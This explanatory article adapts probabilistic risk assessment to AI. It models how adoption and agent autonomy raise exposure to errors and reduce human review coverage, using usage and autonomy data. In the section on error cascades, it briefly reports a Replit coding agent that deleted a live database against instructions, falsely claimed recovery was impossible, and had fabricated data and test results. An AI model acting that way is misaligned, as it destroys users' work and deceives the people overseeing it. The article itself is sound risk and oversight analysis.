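# How AI capability changes the frequency of initiating events through adoption and autonomy

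## Frequency, probability and exposure in a risk model

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause harm. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply by the chance that the safeguards then fail. The nuclear industry was the first to use it on a large scale, in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how PRA's standing rose after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the older analysis had struggled to predict. Researchers have recently begun to adapt PRA to AI.

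AI is particularly hard to handle with this method because the systems keep improving, and improvement can change both of the numbers being multiplied. A more capable AI model may make fewer mistakes per task, so accidents start less often. It may also attract more users, work for longer without anyone checking, and take over jobs where a mistake does more harm. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on which of these changes is larger, and working that out requires knowing where each one enters the calculation.

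### Event trees

Analysts usually lay out an accident as an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Event tree* that the tree starts with an initiating event, a challenge to the plant's normal operation such as a broken cooling pipe. The tree forks at the first safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. The branches can fork again at later safeguards, and each path, called a sequence, ends either in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core.

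Under NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), an initiating event must challenge normal operation and require successful mitigation. These conditions also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands, sending messages and editing files, as well as answering questions. For an agent, the initiating event is the first departure from normal operation that leads to harm unless a safeguard stops it. An example is a command from the agent to delete the wrong folder, where the safeguards could be a reviewer who must approve the command and a backup.

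The tree uses two kinds of number, frequencies and probabilities. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time, such as ten or two hundred a year. A probability has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. In their NRC course, *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, Calley and Knudsen (2016) state that every event in the assessment gets a probability except the initiating event, which gets a frequency. People confuse the two often enough that the NRC glossary warns against it.

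The course calculates how often two systems, B and C, both fail to respond to a disturbance that occurs 10 times a year. The systems share a tank, which fails with probability 0.00001. B also needs two pumps and C needs one, and each pump fails with probability 0.01. Both systems fail if the tank fails, or if C's pump fails together with either of B's. These three cases have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.00021. Multiplying this by 10 disturbances a year gives a frequency of 0.0021 a year, or about once in 480 years.

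The shared tank also shows why the probabilities in a sequence have to be conditional. If a tank failure has disabled B, C is certain to be out too, however reliable it usually is. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, states the general rule that the probability of events A and B both occurring is the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

Each sequence should contain only one frequency. Ten per year times a pure number is still a number per year, but multiplying two frequencies gives events squared per year squared, which is not a meaningful unit here. Some safeguards come with a failure rate, which the analyst has to convert to a probability first. Calley and Knudsen take a pump that fails 0.0001 times per hour of running and has to run for 24 hours. The product, 0.0024, is close enough to the probability of failure to use on the tree. Likewise, if an automatic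 monitor crashes three times a month, the analyst enters the probability that it is down when an error arrives into the AI risk model.

Calley and Knudsen also apply a standard test of importance to both probabilities and frequencies. The test sets a component's failure probability to 1 and measures how much the risk rises. For one of B's pumps, the risk rises 48-fold. For the initiating event, the same test reduces the risk to a tenth, because it lowers the event's frequency from ten a year to one.

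An event can also appear in the wrong role, or in two roles. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Coding Guidance* recommends using one set of frequencies, which covers events such as a total loss of the main water supply to the steam generators, only in trees that do not already include that loss as a conditional failure. Otherwise the same loss could count twice. This mistake is even easier to make with AI.

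Sometimes a decision-maker wants the chance of at least one event in a period. If events arrive independently at a steady frequency λ, that chance over a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When the expected number of events is small, the probability is close to it, so 0.1 expected events correspond to a probability of 0.095. The gap widens as the expected number grows. At 0.5 expected events the probability is 0.39, and at 22 it is within a billionth of 1. Doubling the expected number from 22 to 44 doubles the expected harm but barely changes the probability, which makes the probability a poor measure for a technology whose use is growing.

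### The equation

Another example from Calley and Knudsen is close to what an AI risk model needs. They consider 100 reactors operating for 40 years, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. That gives 4,000 reactor-years and 0.4 expected accidents, or a 33% chance of at least one. The 4,000 reactor-years are the exposure (N), the number of opportunities for an initiating event. The 1 in 10,000 corresponds to an event rate (r), the number of events per unit of exposure, although here the events are whole accidents rather than initiating events.

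Nuclear analysts can often leave exposure in the background, since they quote frequencies per reactor-year and the number of reactors changes slowly. The number of things AI agents do in a year can change much faster, so exposure needs a symbol of its own. For agents a convenient unit is the single action, such as one command or one message, and N counts every action in the year whether or not anyone reviews it. The main equation is:

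**Harms per year = sum over task classes of (N × r × b₁ × b₂ × …)**

A task class is a group of uses with similar stakes and similar event rates. Each b is a safeguard failure probability, meaning the probability that a safeguard does not stop the sequence, given the initiating event and the failure of the safeguards before it. N × r is actions per year times events per action, which gives events per year. The b terms have no units and do not change the unit of the result, so N × r is the only frequency in the sequence.

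Exposure itself breaks into parts that can change for different reasons:

**N = users × tasks per user per year × actions per task × share of actions in the class**

The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, and all of the work in it falls in a single task class. The AI model in the example is called the old model so that a more capable replacement can be introduced later.

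| Term | Unit | Old model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | people | 50,000 |
| Tasks per user | tasks per person per year | 20 |
| Actions per task | actions per task | 20 |
| Share in the class | none | 1 |
| Exposure, N | actions per year | 20 million |
| Event rate, r | initiating events per action | 0.00001 |
| Initiating events, N × r | events per year | 200 |
| Review fails, b₁ | none | 0.44 |
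| Second safeguard fails, b₂ | none | 0.25 |
| Harms | harms per year | 22 |

The agents carry out 1 million tasks a year at 20 actions each, and one action in 100,000 is an initiating event, so there are 200 initiating events a year. The first safeguard is review. Reviewers check 80% of actions before they take effect (the review coverage) and catch 70% of the errors in the actions they check (the detection probability). Review therefore stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the errors. The other 44%, or 88 a year, reach the second safeguard, say a backup that fails to restore the data one time in four. That leaves 22 harms a year.

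Of the 200 errors, 40 occur in actions that nobody checks, and reviewers miss 48 of the other 160, which together give the 0.44. Perfect reviewers would catch the 48 but not the 40, so the yearly total would fall from 22 harms to 10, and no further unless coverage also rose. The calculation also assumes that errors are as common among unchecked actions as among checked ones. If people choose the riskier actions to review, more than 80% of errors occur in checked actions, and the model should use that higher share.

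The 88 is the demand rate on the backup, the number of times a year someone has to rely on it. It has the unit of a frequency, but it is calculated from the earlier terms, so it is not multiplied by them again.

The model sums over task classes because averaging across them can misstate the total harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two classes have 10 million actions each. In the first, r is 0.00001 and the safeguards together fail 10% of the time; in the second, r is 0.00003 and they fail 50% of the time. The classes produce 10 and 150 harms, for a total of 160. An analyst who first averages the rates and the failure probabilities gets 20 million × 0.00002 × 0.3, or 120. This understates the harm by a quarter because errors are more common in the class with weaker safeguards.

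Consequence, the size of each harm, is a separate term outside the equation. Calley and Knudsen define risk as frequency times consequence, so an analyst can multiply 22 harms a year by a cost per harm to get an expected loss per year. But 22 lost afternoons and one destroyed customer database might have the same expected loss, and few managers would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell likewise objects that defining risk as expected loss is not enough for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the extremes. Recording frequency and consequence separately for each task class preserves the difference.

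### Where capability enters

Capability (c) is, roughly, how difficult a task the AI model can complete reliably. It is not a term in the equation, but it may affect every term, and not all in the same direction. Touzet and colleagues make the related point that capability test scores are inputs to a risk model, though developers too often present them as its output.

A better model should have a lower r on any fixed set of tasks. People may then use it more, which raises the number of users and the tasks per user. They may also give it longer jobs, which raises the actions per task, and trust it with work they used to do themselves, which shifts exposure into classes where mistakes do more harm and r may be higher. Coverage may fall because the model's record looks good or because there is too much output to review. Detection could improve or worsen, since the remaining errors may be harder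 to spot but the tools for spotting them also improve.

A drop in r is therefore not enough to conclude that initiating events will become less frequent. If a new model errs half as often per action but takes three times as many actions, initiating events increase by half. We have to measure whether each of these effects exists and how large it is.

### Initiating events in published AI frameworks

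*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed adaptation of PRA to AI so far. Its pathways begin before the initiating event, with "source aspects", which are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, such as access to the internet. The assessor asks what harm each aspect could lead to and writes a scenario that names the initiating event. To estimate likelihood, the assessor breaks the scenario into steps. In the paper's simplified example, the assessor multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if it is misused.

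All three factors are probabilities, so the result is also a probability, and exposure has no term of its own. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities each step will have over the chosen time frame, but assessors have to include that number in a probability estimate. The final estimate goes into a likelihood band, the highest of which runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1. If the time frame is a year, anything expected more than about once in ten years falls in that top band. This loses little information for rare catastrophes, because a small frequency and a small probability are nearly the same number. The framework's severity scale also starts high, at one death or $10 million in damage. Frequent agent errors like those of the old model would get the same score whether they caused 22 harms a year or 44.

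Touzet and colleagues give a short event tree as an illustration. Its initiating event is the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). The branches cover whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. Releases happen a few times a year at most, so the initiating event's frequency is low and doesn't measure how much the model is used. The first branch is "yes" whether one attacker adapts the model or a thousand do. This is acceptable in an illustration, but an analyst studying the effect of growing use would have to make each attempted attack the initiating event.

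The choice of initiating event determines what the risk model counts as exposure. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, lists several candidates: a jailbreak (a way round the AI model's safety training) followed by hostile use, fine-tuning that changes the AI model's behaviour, a mistake or hallucination, and a sudden jump in capabilities. Exposure to these is naturally measured in attempts, training runs, outputs and new models, respectively. No single N covers all four, and each needs its own event tree.

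Initiating events are easier to identify in physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Idaho National Laboratory (2007) defines a large loss-of-coolant accident in one type of reactor as a break of more than 0.1 square feet in a pipe of the primary system. Engineers can measure the break and agree on whether the event has happened. They may disagree about a delete command, because the same command is right or wrong depending on what the user wanted, and somebody has to judge each case before r can be reported.

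Analysts also cannot estimate an AI system's failure rate in the usual way, as engineers do when they estimate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern neural networks do not divide into parts in this way, and that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing the behaviour the analyst is trying to measure. Some of the harms they consider involve no malfunction, whereas a pump that works perfectly rarely starts an accident. They separate hazards of incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something people don't want.

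Nuclear risk models also have to work with scarce data. Large pipe breaks are so rare that the Idaho laboratory's frequency for them comes from a structured survey of experts. AI agents act millions of times and usually leave a log, so the data for estimating r for common errors is better than what the nuclear industry had for large pipe breaks. Gradual harms fit the equation worst. Wisakanto and colleagues describe small biases in automated medical diagnoses that build up as more hospitals adopt similar systems, which makes it hard to identify any one action as the initiating event.

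## How better models lead to more use

People don't give an AI model tasks they expect it to do badly, so it makes no errors on those tasks. An improvement that makes the model good enough to use can therefore increase the number of errors. More tasks become worth handing over, each one costs less, and people who had no use for the earlier model start using the new one.

### The adoption threshold

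Suppose a task is worth V dollars if the model does it properly and costs L dollars if the model botches it, and the model succeeds with probability p. Ignoring the price of the model and any other way to get the task done, handing it over brings in pV − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

**p > L / (V + L)**

If a task gains the user $100 when done correctly and costs $400 when botched, delegating it to a model is worthwhile on average only if the model succeeds more than 80% of the time (400/500). A model that succeeds 78% of the time loses the user an average of $10 per task, so a sensible user gives it none. At 85%, the average gain is $25, and the user delegates every such task. The model's failure rate falls from 22% to 15%, but its total failures rise from none to 15% of all such tasks. Total failures fall again as the model improves further, reaching 5% of tasks when it succeeds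 95% of the time.

Users don't know p exactly, and V and L differ between users, so adoption rises gradually. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a similar model of demand for language models, in which consumers buy once a model's quality passes their own minimum, and better models pass more people's minimum.

A price of k dollars per task raises the threshold to (L + k)/(V + L). In the example, a price of $10 raises it from 80% to only 82%, because a failed task costs so much more than running the model. Price matters more for small jobs. If labelling a photo is worth $1 and a wrong label costs 20 cents, the threshold is 58% at a price of 50 cents and 21% at a price of 5 cents.

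The alternative to a model is often a person, who also costs money and makes mistakes. Suppose a person gets the $100 task right 95% of the time and charges $40, for an average gain of $35. A model that costs $2 per task matches this gain at a success rate of 87.4%. A user who considers only money will switch to the model once its success rate is above that, even if it fails about two and a half times as often as the person.

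Safeguards also lower the threshold. If a backup undoes three out of four botched tasks, the expected cost of a botch falls to $100 and the threshold to 50%. The 78% model is now worth using, and 5.5% of the tasks end in harm, whereas none did before. An analyst who adds the backup to a risk model but leaves exposure unchanged will miss this increase in harm.

The next example, also invented, has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, all with a threshold of 80%.

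| Model | Success on easy, medium and hard tasks | Tasks handed over | Failures | Failures per task handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95%, 78%, 50% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second | 98%, 85%, 65% | 200 | 17 | 8.5% |
| Third | 99%, 95%, 82% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Fourth | 99.5%, 99%, 95% | 300 | 6.5 | 2.2% |

Each model is better than the one before at every kind of task, but the number of failures keeps rising until users have delegated every task. The second model has a higher average failure rate than the first because users give it harder tasks.

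### How much use has grown

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese news brief *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year and passed 1 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

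The volume of text that language models read and write has grown much faster than the number of users. Providers measure it in tokens, which are word fragments. Rijo puts the traffic from software that calls Google's models directly at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an almost 14,000-fold increase. OpenRouter started small and probably won some of this business from other sellers, but its volume grew no faster than the total Google reports across its own products.

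Neither measure is a good substitute for N. User counts don't measure how much each person does. Token counts include the hidden reasoning that newer models produce before they answer (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025, *State of AI*), so a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens for the same action. Growth in actions is probably somewhere between the two, and an analyst who needs to know it should count actions in the logs.

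### Prices and the response to them

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Zhang and colleagues estimate a slower decline of 71% a year, or a little over threefold. They track list prices, weighted by use, while holding capability, speed and other features constant.

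Both figures describe the price of a fixed level of capability. The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but finds no clear trend for flagship models.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated how strongly use responds to price. Several companies often host the same open model (one whose weights anyone can download) at different prices. The researchers compared daily token sales across these hosts, controlling for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. A host whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens, an elasticity of −1.1. Some of those customers had only switched from another host, so total use must respond less than this. Aubakirova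 and colleagues also found that overall demand on OpenRouter was not very sensitive to price.

Demirer and colleagues take their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. Spending rises only if the price elasticity of total use is more negative than −1, but exposure grows if use responds to lower prices at all. If the elasticity were only −0.5, a 13-fold price drop would multiply use by 3.6, and the rate of initiating events per use would have to fall by the same factor to keep the number of events constant. The long-run response could be larger, since firms take time to decide what to use AI for, but nobody has yet measured it well.

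### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced a more direct measure of the work people could hand over to AI in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents real, paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also cut the price per token by a fifth between the two versions, which will make it hard to tell whether any new use came from the better work or the lower price.

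A success rate of 41.3% is far below the 80% threshold in the earlier example, but a client who inspects the work before using it loses much less when the work is bad. If a failed attempt at a $100 project wastes only $20 of the client's time, the threshold falls to 17%. Fable 5.1 would barely have passed that threshold, and Fable 5.2 passes it easily. Clients who used Fable 5.2 would receive about 59 inadequate results per 100 projects and would depend on their own inspection to catch the harmful ones.

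The index is therefore not a forecast of how much freelance work will go to AI, which also depends on how serious failures are and whether clients can tell in advance which projects an agent will do well. If an agent succeeds mostly at a few kinds of project, clients can give it just those.

### Gross and net exposure

A new model does some work that an older model or a person used to do. Gross exposure counts all of the new model's work, while net exposure subtracts the work it displaced. To calculate the change in risk, the analyst has to subtract the errors in the displaced work from the new model's errors, rather than rely on net exposure alone, because the error rates differ.

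Suppose a new model does 300 tasks and fails at 5% of them, for 15 failures. Previously, an older model did 100 of these tasks and failed at 10%, people did another 100 and failed at 4%, and nobody did the remaining 100, for a total of 14 failures.

| Where the task came from | Failures before | Failures now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| People | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| New work | 0 | 5 | +5 |
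| Total | 14 | 15 | +1 |

The operator of the new model needs the gross figure, because its safeguards must handle all 15 failures. A regulator who wants to know whether the world has become riskier needs the net figure, which is 1.

Market data suggest that the share of a new model's use that displaces use of existing models varies a lot. Demirer and colleagues looked at OpenRouter traffic in the 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, displaced little use of other popular models and seemed to add to total use. Most major releases had no visible effect on the growth of total tokens. But this method would miss a slow effect, and the steady supply of better models may have contributed to the trend against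 which the researchers judged each release.

Over a year, newer models seem to displace older ones less completely. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses over 90% of its share of OpenRouter revenue in its first year, mostly to newer rivals. But the market grew about twelvefold in that time, so the median leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than shortly after launch. List prices rarely change, so its use had probably held up as well. Most of the newer models' traffic was therefore additional, not taken from older models. The 8% figure makes the decline look smaller because it excludes models that were no longer on sale, and the drop is 39% under a different definition of "leading".

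Even traffic that is new to OpenRouter may replace work done elsewhere, including by people. Token data cannot show whether it does, so an analyst has to find out separately who did the work before and how often they got it wrong.

### Price, product design and habit

People may use more AI mainly because it is cheap, familiar or already in their software, not because it is more capable. The release data give this some support. The two releases that stood out in total tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, were both fast and cheap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most capable models of its day but mostly replaced its predecessor.

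Habit also affects which models people use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users of a model stay with it far longer than later users do, which they attribute to a good early fit between the model and the users' needs. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud service, most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them.

Price explains only part of which models people use. Open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet they processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. The average price paid per token stayed roughly level that year while the models in use became more capable, so buyers were taking much of the gain in value for money as better models rather than lower prices.

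Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about 15, while halving its price multiplies the share by only about 1.6. On these estimates, a model one standard deviation less capable than another would have to be about 50 times cheaper to get the same share. The true figure is probably lower, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

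These estimates explain which model people choose, but not how much work they give to AI in total. The case that better models increase total use is weaker. It rests mostly on the threshold argument and on the long rise in use as models improved, though falling prices could also explain that rise.

The cause of the growth matters for a risk model because it affects r. When people use AI more because it has become more reliable, N rises and r falls. If they use it more because it is cheaper or because a button has appeared in their email program, N still rises, but r may not change. The number of tasks people hand over is the number worth handing over multiplied by the share they actually hand over. If the number worth handing over goes from 1 million to 1.5 million and the share from 10% to 30%, use grows from 100,000 tasks to 450,000. The larger pool of suitable tasks accounts for a factor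 of 1.5. The other factor of 3 comes from uptake, which capability may have influenced but did not determine alone.

### Delay and saturation

Use can lag well behind capability. OpenAI aimed to reach 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but was still just short of that in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Firms also need products built around the models. Demirer and colleagues write that such applications are still in their infancy outside a few industries (later journal version of their paper, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*).

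Error rates can change much sooner than use does. Zhang and colleagues note that consumer apps usually switch their default model on the day of a release, so users get the new model without choosing it. Businesses that have tested their software with a particular model switch more slowly. If a new default model immediately halves the event rate per use and use takes a year to triple, initiating events first fall by half and later rise above their old level, so a review one month after the release would show an improvement in safety.

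Growth from new adoption also has a limit. Once people have given AI all their tasks of some kind, a better model can only reduce failures, as the fourth model does in the table of easy, medium and hard tasks. For some uses, greater capability may already bring little new adoption. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a model's share about twentyfold in programming but less than twofold in trivia, and Demirer and colleagues found that translation users mostly chose cheap, less capable models. Better models will probably bring few new translation tasks, though lower prices might still bring more. Exposure can keep growing even after the number of users stops growing, because each user can give AI more tasks and each task can involve more actions.

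### Reach and autonomy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a model's reach as a sign of danger in its own right. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind this label if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, but must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when doing so.

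Two of the criteria concern reach. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations includes autonomy, scalability, the tools the model can access, the number of tasks it can do without additional training, and its ability to learn new tasks. The remaining criteria are the number of parameters, the training data, the training computation, and the kinds of input and output.

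The number of registered users is only a rough measure of the first factor of N, because a registered business may run an app with millions of customers or may never have come back after signing up. Autonomy and access to tools affect how many actions a model takes per task, but the annex does not require a count of tasks or actions. Two models with 10,000 business users each would both meet the presumption, even if one answered a few questions a day for each business and the other ran thousands of commands.

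## How greater autonomy adds actions and removes checks

Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person directing or approving each step. An agent with little autonomy might propose one command and wait, while an agent with a lot might run 200 commands and report back at the end. Giving agents more autonomy raises the number of actions per task, which is part of N. It also lowers review coverage, which is part of b₁, the probability that review fails to stop an error:

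**b₁ = 1 − (review coverage × detection probability)**

With the old model from the first example, reviewers checked 80% of actions and caught 70% of the errors in them, so b₁ was 0.44. If they check only 60%, b₁ rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. The agents make no more errors, but about a third more errors reach the backup, and harms rise from 22 a year to 29. If the agents also take 40 actions per task instead of 20, there are 400 initiating events and 58 harms a year. The event rate per action would have to fall by 62% to bring harms back to 22.

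The damage from lost coverage is limited because b₁ can't exceed 1, whereas the number of actions per task has no such limit. Ending review altogether would multiply the old model's harms by 2.3. Lost coverage does more damage when reviewers catch more of the errors they look at. If they caught 95%, the same fall in coverage would raise b₁ from 0.24 to 0.43, an increase of 79%.

Coverage can fall without anyone deciding to check less. On a 20-action task, 80% coverage means checking 16 actions. If tasks grow to 40 actions and reviewers still have time for only 16, coverage drops to 40%. Reviewers still catch 112 errors a year, so all 200 additional errors get past them and harms rise to 72. Anthropic's staff have run into this limit. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working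 week to read everything their agents produce.

### Counting tasks, actions or hours

An analyst can count exposure in tasks, actions or hours, as long as the event rate uses the same unit. The choice of unit matters when autonomy changes. In the next example, agents do 1 million tasks a year, at three minutes each, before and after the change. They work twice as fast afterwards, so they take 40 actions per task instead of 20. The chance of an error per action stays the same.

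| Unit | Exposure before | Exposure after | Event rate before | Event rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 million | 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Action | 20 million | 40 million | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Agent-hour | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Every row gives 200 events before and 400 after. But an analyst making a forecast usually has only the old rate, and here only the rate per action is unchanged. Multiplying the old rate per task or per hour by the new number of tasks or hours would give 200 events, half the true number.

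Counting tasks does not account for the greater risk of long ones. If each action has the same independent chance r of being an initiating event, the chance of at least one such event in a task of n actions is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.0001, that chance is 0.2% for a 20-action task and about 18% for a 2,000-action task, though each counts as one task. To make the long task as safe as the short one, r would have to fall to about one in a million.

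Another drawback of measuring in hours is that agents work in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Hours are still the right unit for hazards that build up with time, such as an agent holding a password that someone could steal.

Actions can also range from changing a line of text to running a script that changes thousands of files. If a new model writes one script where the old one issued fifty commands, the number of actions falls while the amount of work stays the same, and each action can do more harm. The analyst then has to estimate r again.

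### When one error leads to another

The 18% figure assumes that an error early in a task doesn't make later errors more likely, but it often does. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then draw a wrong conclusion from the result.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model incidents with a Hawkes process, in which the current rate of incidents is a baseline plus a boost from every past incident, and each boost fades with time. They distinguish false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and either kind can raise the rate of the other. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already read.

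Small changes in how many further incidents each incident triggers can have large effects. If each incident triggers 0.5 further incidents on average, every original incident leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in total, including itself. If the average is 0.8, the total is 5. A new model with half the baseline rate of original incidents would therefore have more incidents overall if this average rose from 0.5 to 0.8. If the average is 1 or above, a cascade may never die out.

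Clustering changes how errors are distributed across tasks but not their expected number, provided that r is an average over tasks of the same length. A 2,000-action task with r = 0.0001 has 0.2 errors on average. If errors always come in groups of four, about 5% of such tasks contain errors, compared with 18% if errors are independent, but those tasks contain four each. An r measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones, because cascades have less time to develop in short tasks.

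Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones. They fitted models with and without incident history to logs of coding agents, then compared forecasts on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. The model with history did better, by roughly as much as a forecaster would gain from rating each incident a fifth more likely. History also improved predictions across 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures, in a benchmark where agents' goals conflict with constraints.

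This evidence is modest. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and their incident labels provisional. Errors may also occur together because some sessions are harder than others, rather than because one error causes the next. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues tests more directly whether errors cause later errors. When the experimenters planted errors in a model's record of earlier steps, its accuracy on later steps fell. Larger models had the same problem, but the reasoning models they tested did not, so cascades may be weaker in agents built on models that reason before answering.

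If errors cluster, the first one is a reason to check the rest of the session more closely. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. It had made up data and test results earlier in the project.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Some of the most detailed data on autonomy in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but could examine each action only in isolation. Privacy rules kept them from reading the material, so Claude did much of the classification.

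A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable.

These longer turns added little to total exposure. Even if every turn in the top 1% had become 20 minutes longer, the average turn would have grown by only 12 seconds. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which probably increased N far more. The long turns matter because a lot can happen in one before anyone steps in.

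Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. If users approved every action in their other sessions, and all sessions had the same number of actions, coverage would fall from 80% to 60%, as in the example above. If the sessions without approval contained twice as many actions as the others, coverage would fall from 67% to 43%.

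Experience may not explain the whole difference. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise may come from people discovering that they could change the setting.

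Among the agents built by other companies, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so the share with nobody involved was about two and a half times as high on complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A person who was involved also didn't necessarily check the action before it took effect, though customers may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The comparison is between tasks, not dates, so it doesn't establish that the share of actions involving a person is falling, but it suggests that the share will fall if people hand over more complex work and supervise it as they do now.

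### Capability is only one cause

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced jumps, and that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed. Later data support this, since the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January even though the models hadn't become worse. Anthropic suggests this happened because new users had arrived and people had returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

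The smooth trend is weaker evidence against capability being one of several causes. People may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, and that delay would spread the effect of a sudden improvement over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models probably explain some of this change, though the staff were also learning to use the tool.

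Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could keep rising even if models stopped improving, and an analyst can't calculate it from capability alone. Product settings can change autonomy quickly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a change after which users on three of Anthropic's paid plans no longer start with manual approval of every action. The company presents auto mode as a way to let the agent work for longer while catching more dangerous commands. A risk model should treat this change as replacing a human check with an automatic one, which has its own coverage and detection probability.

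### Whether monitoring replaces approval

More experienced Claude Code users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that, with experience, people switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than supervising less.

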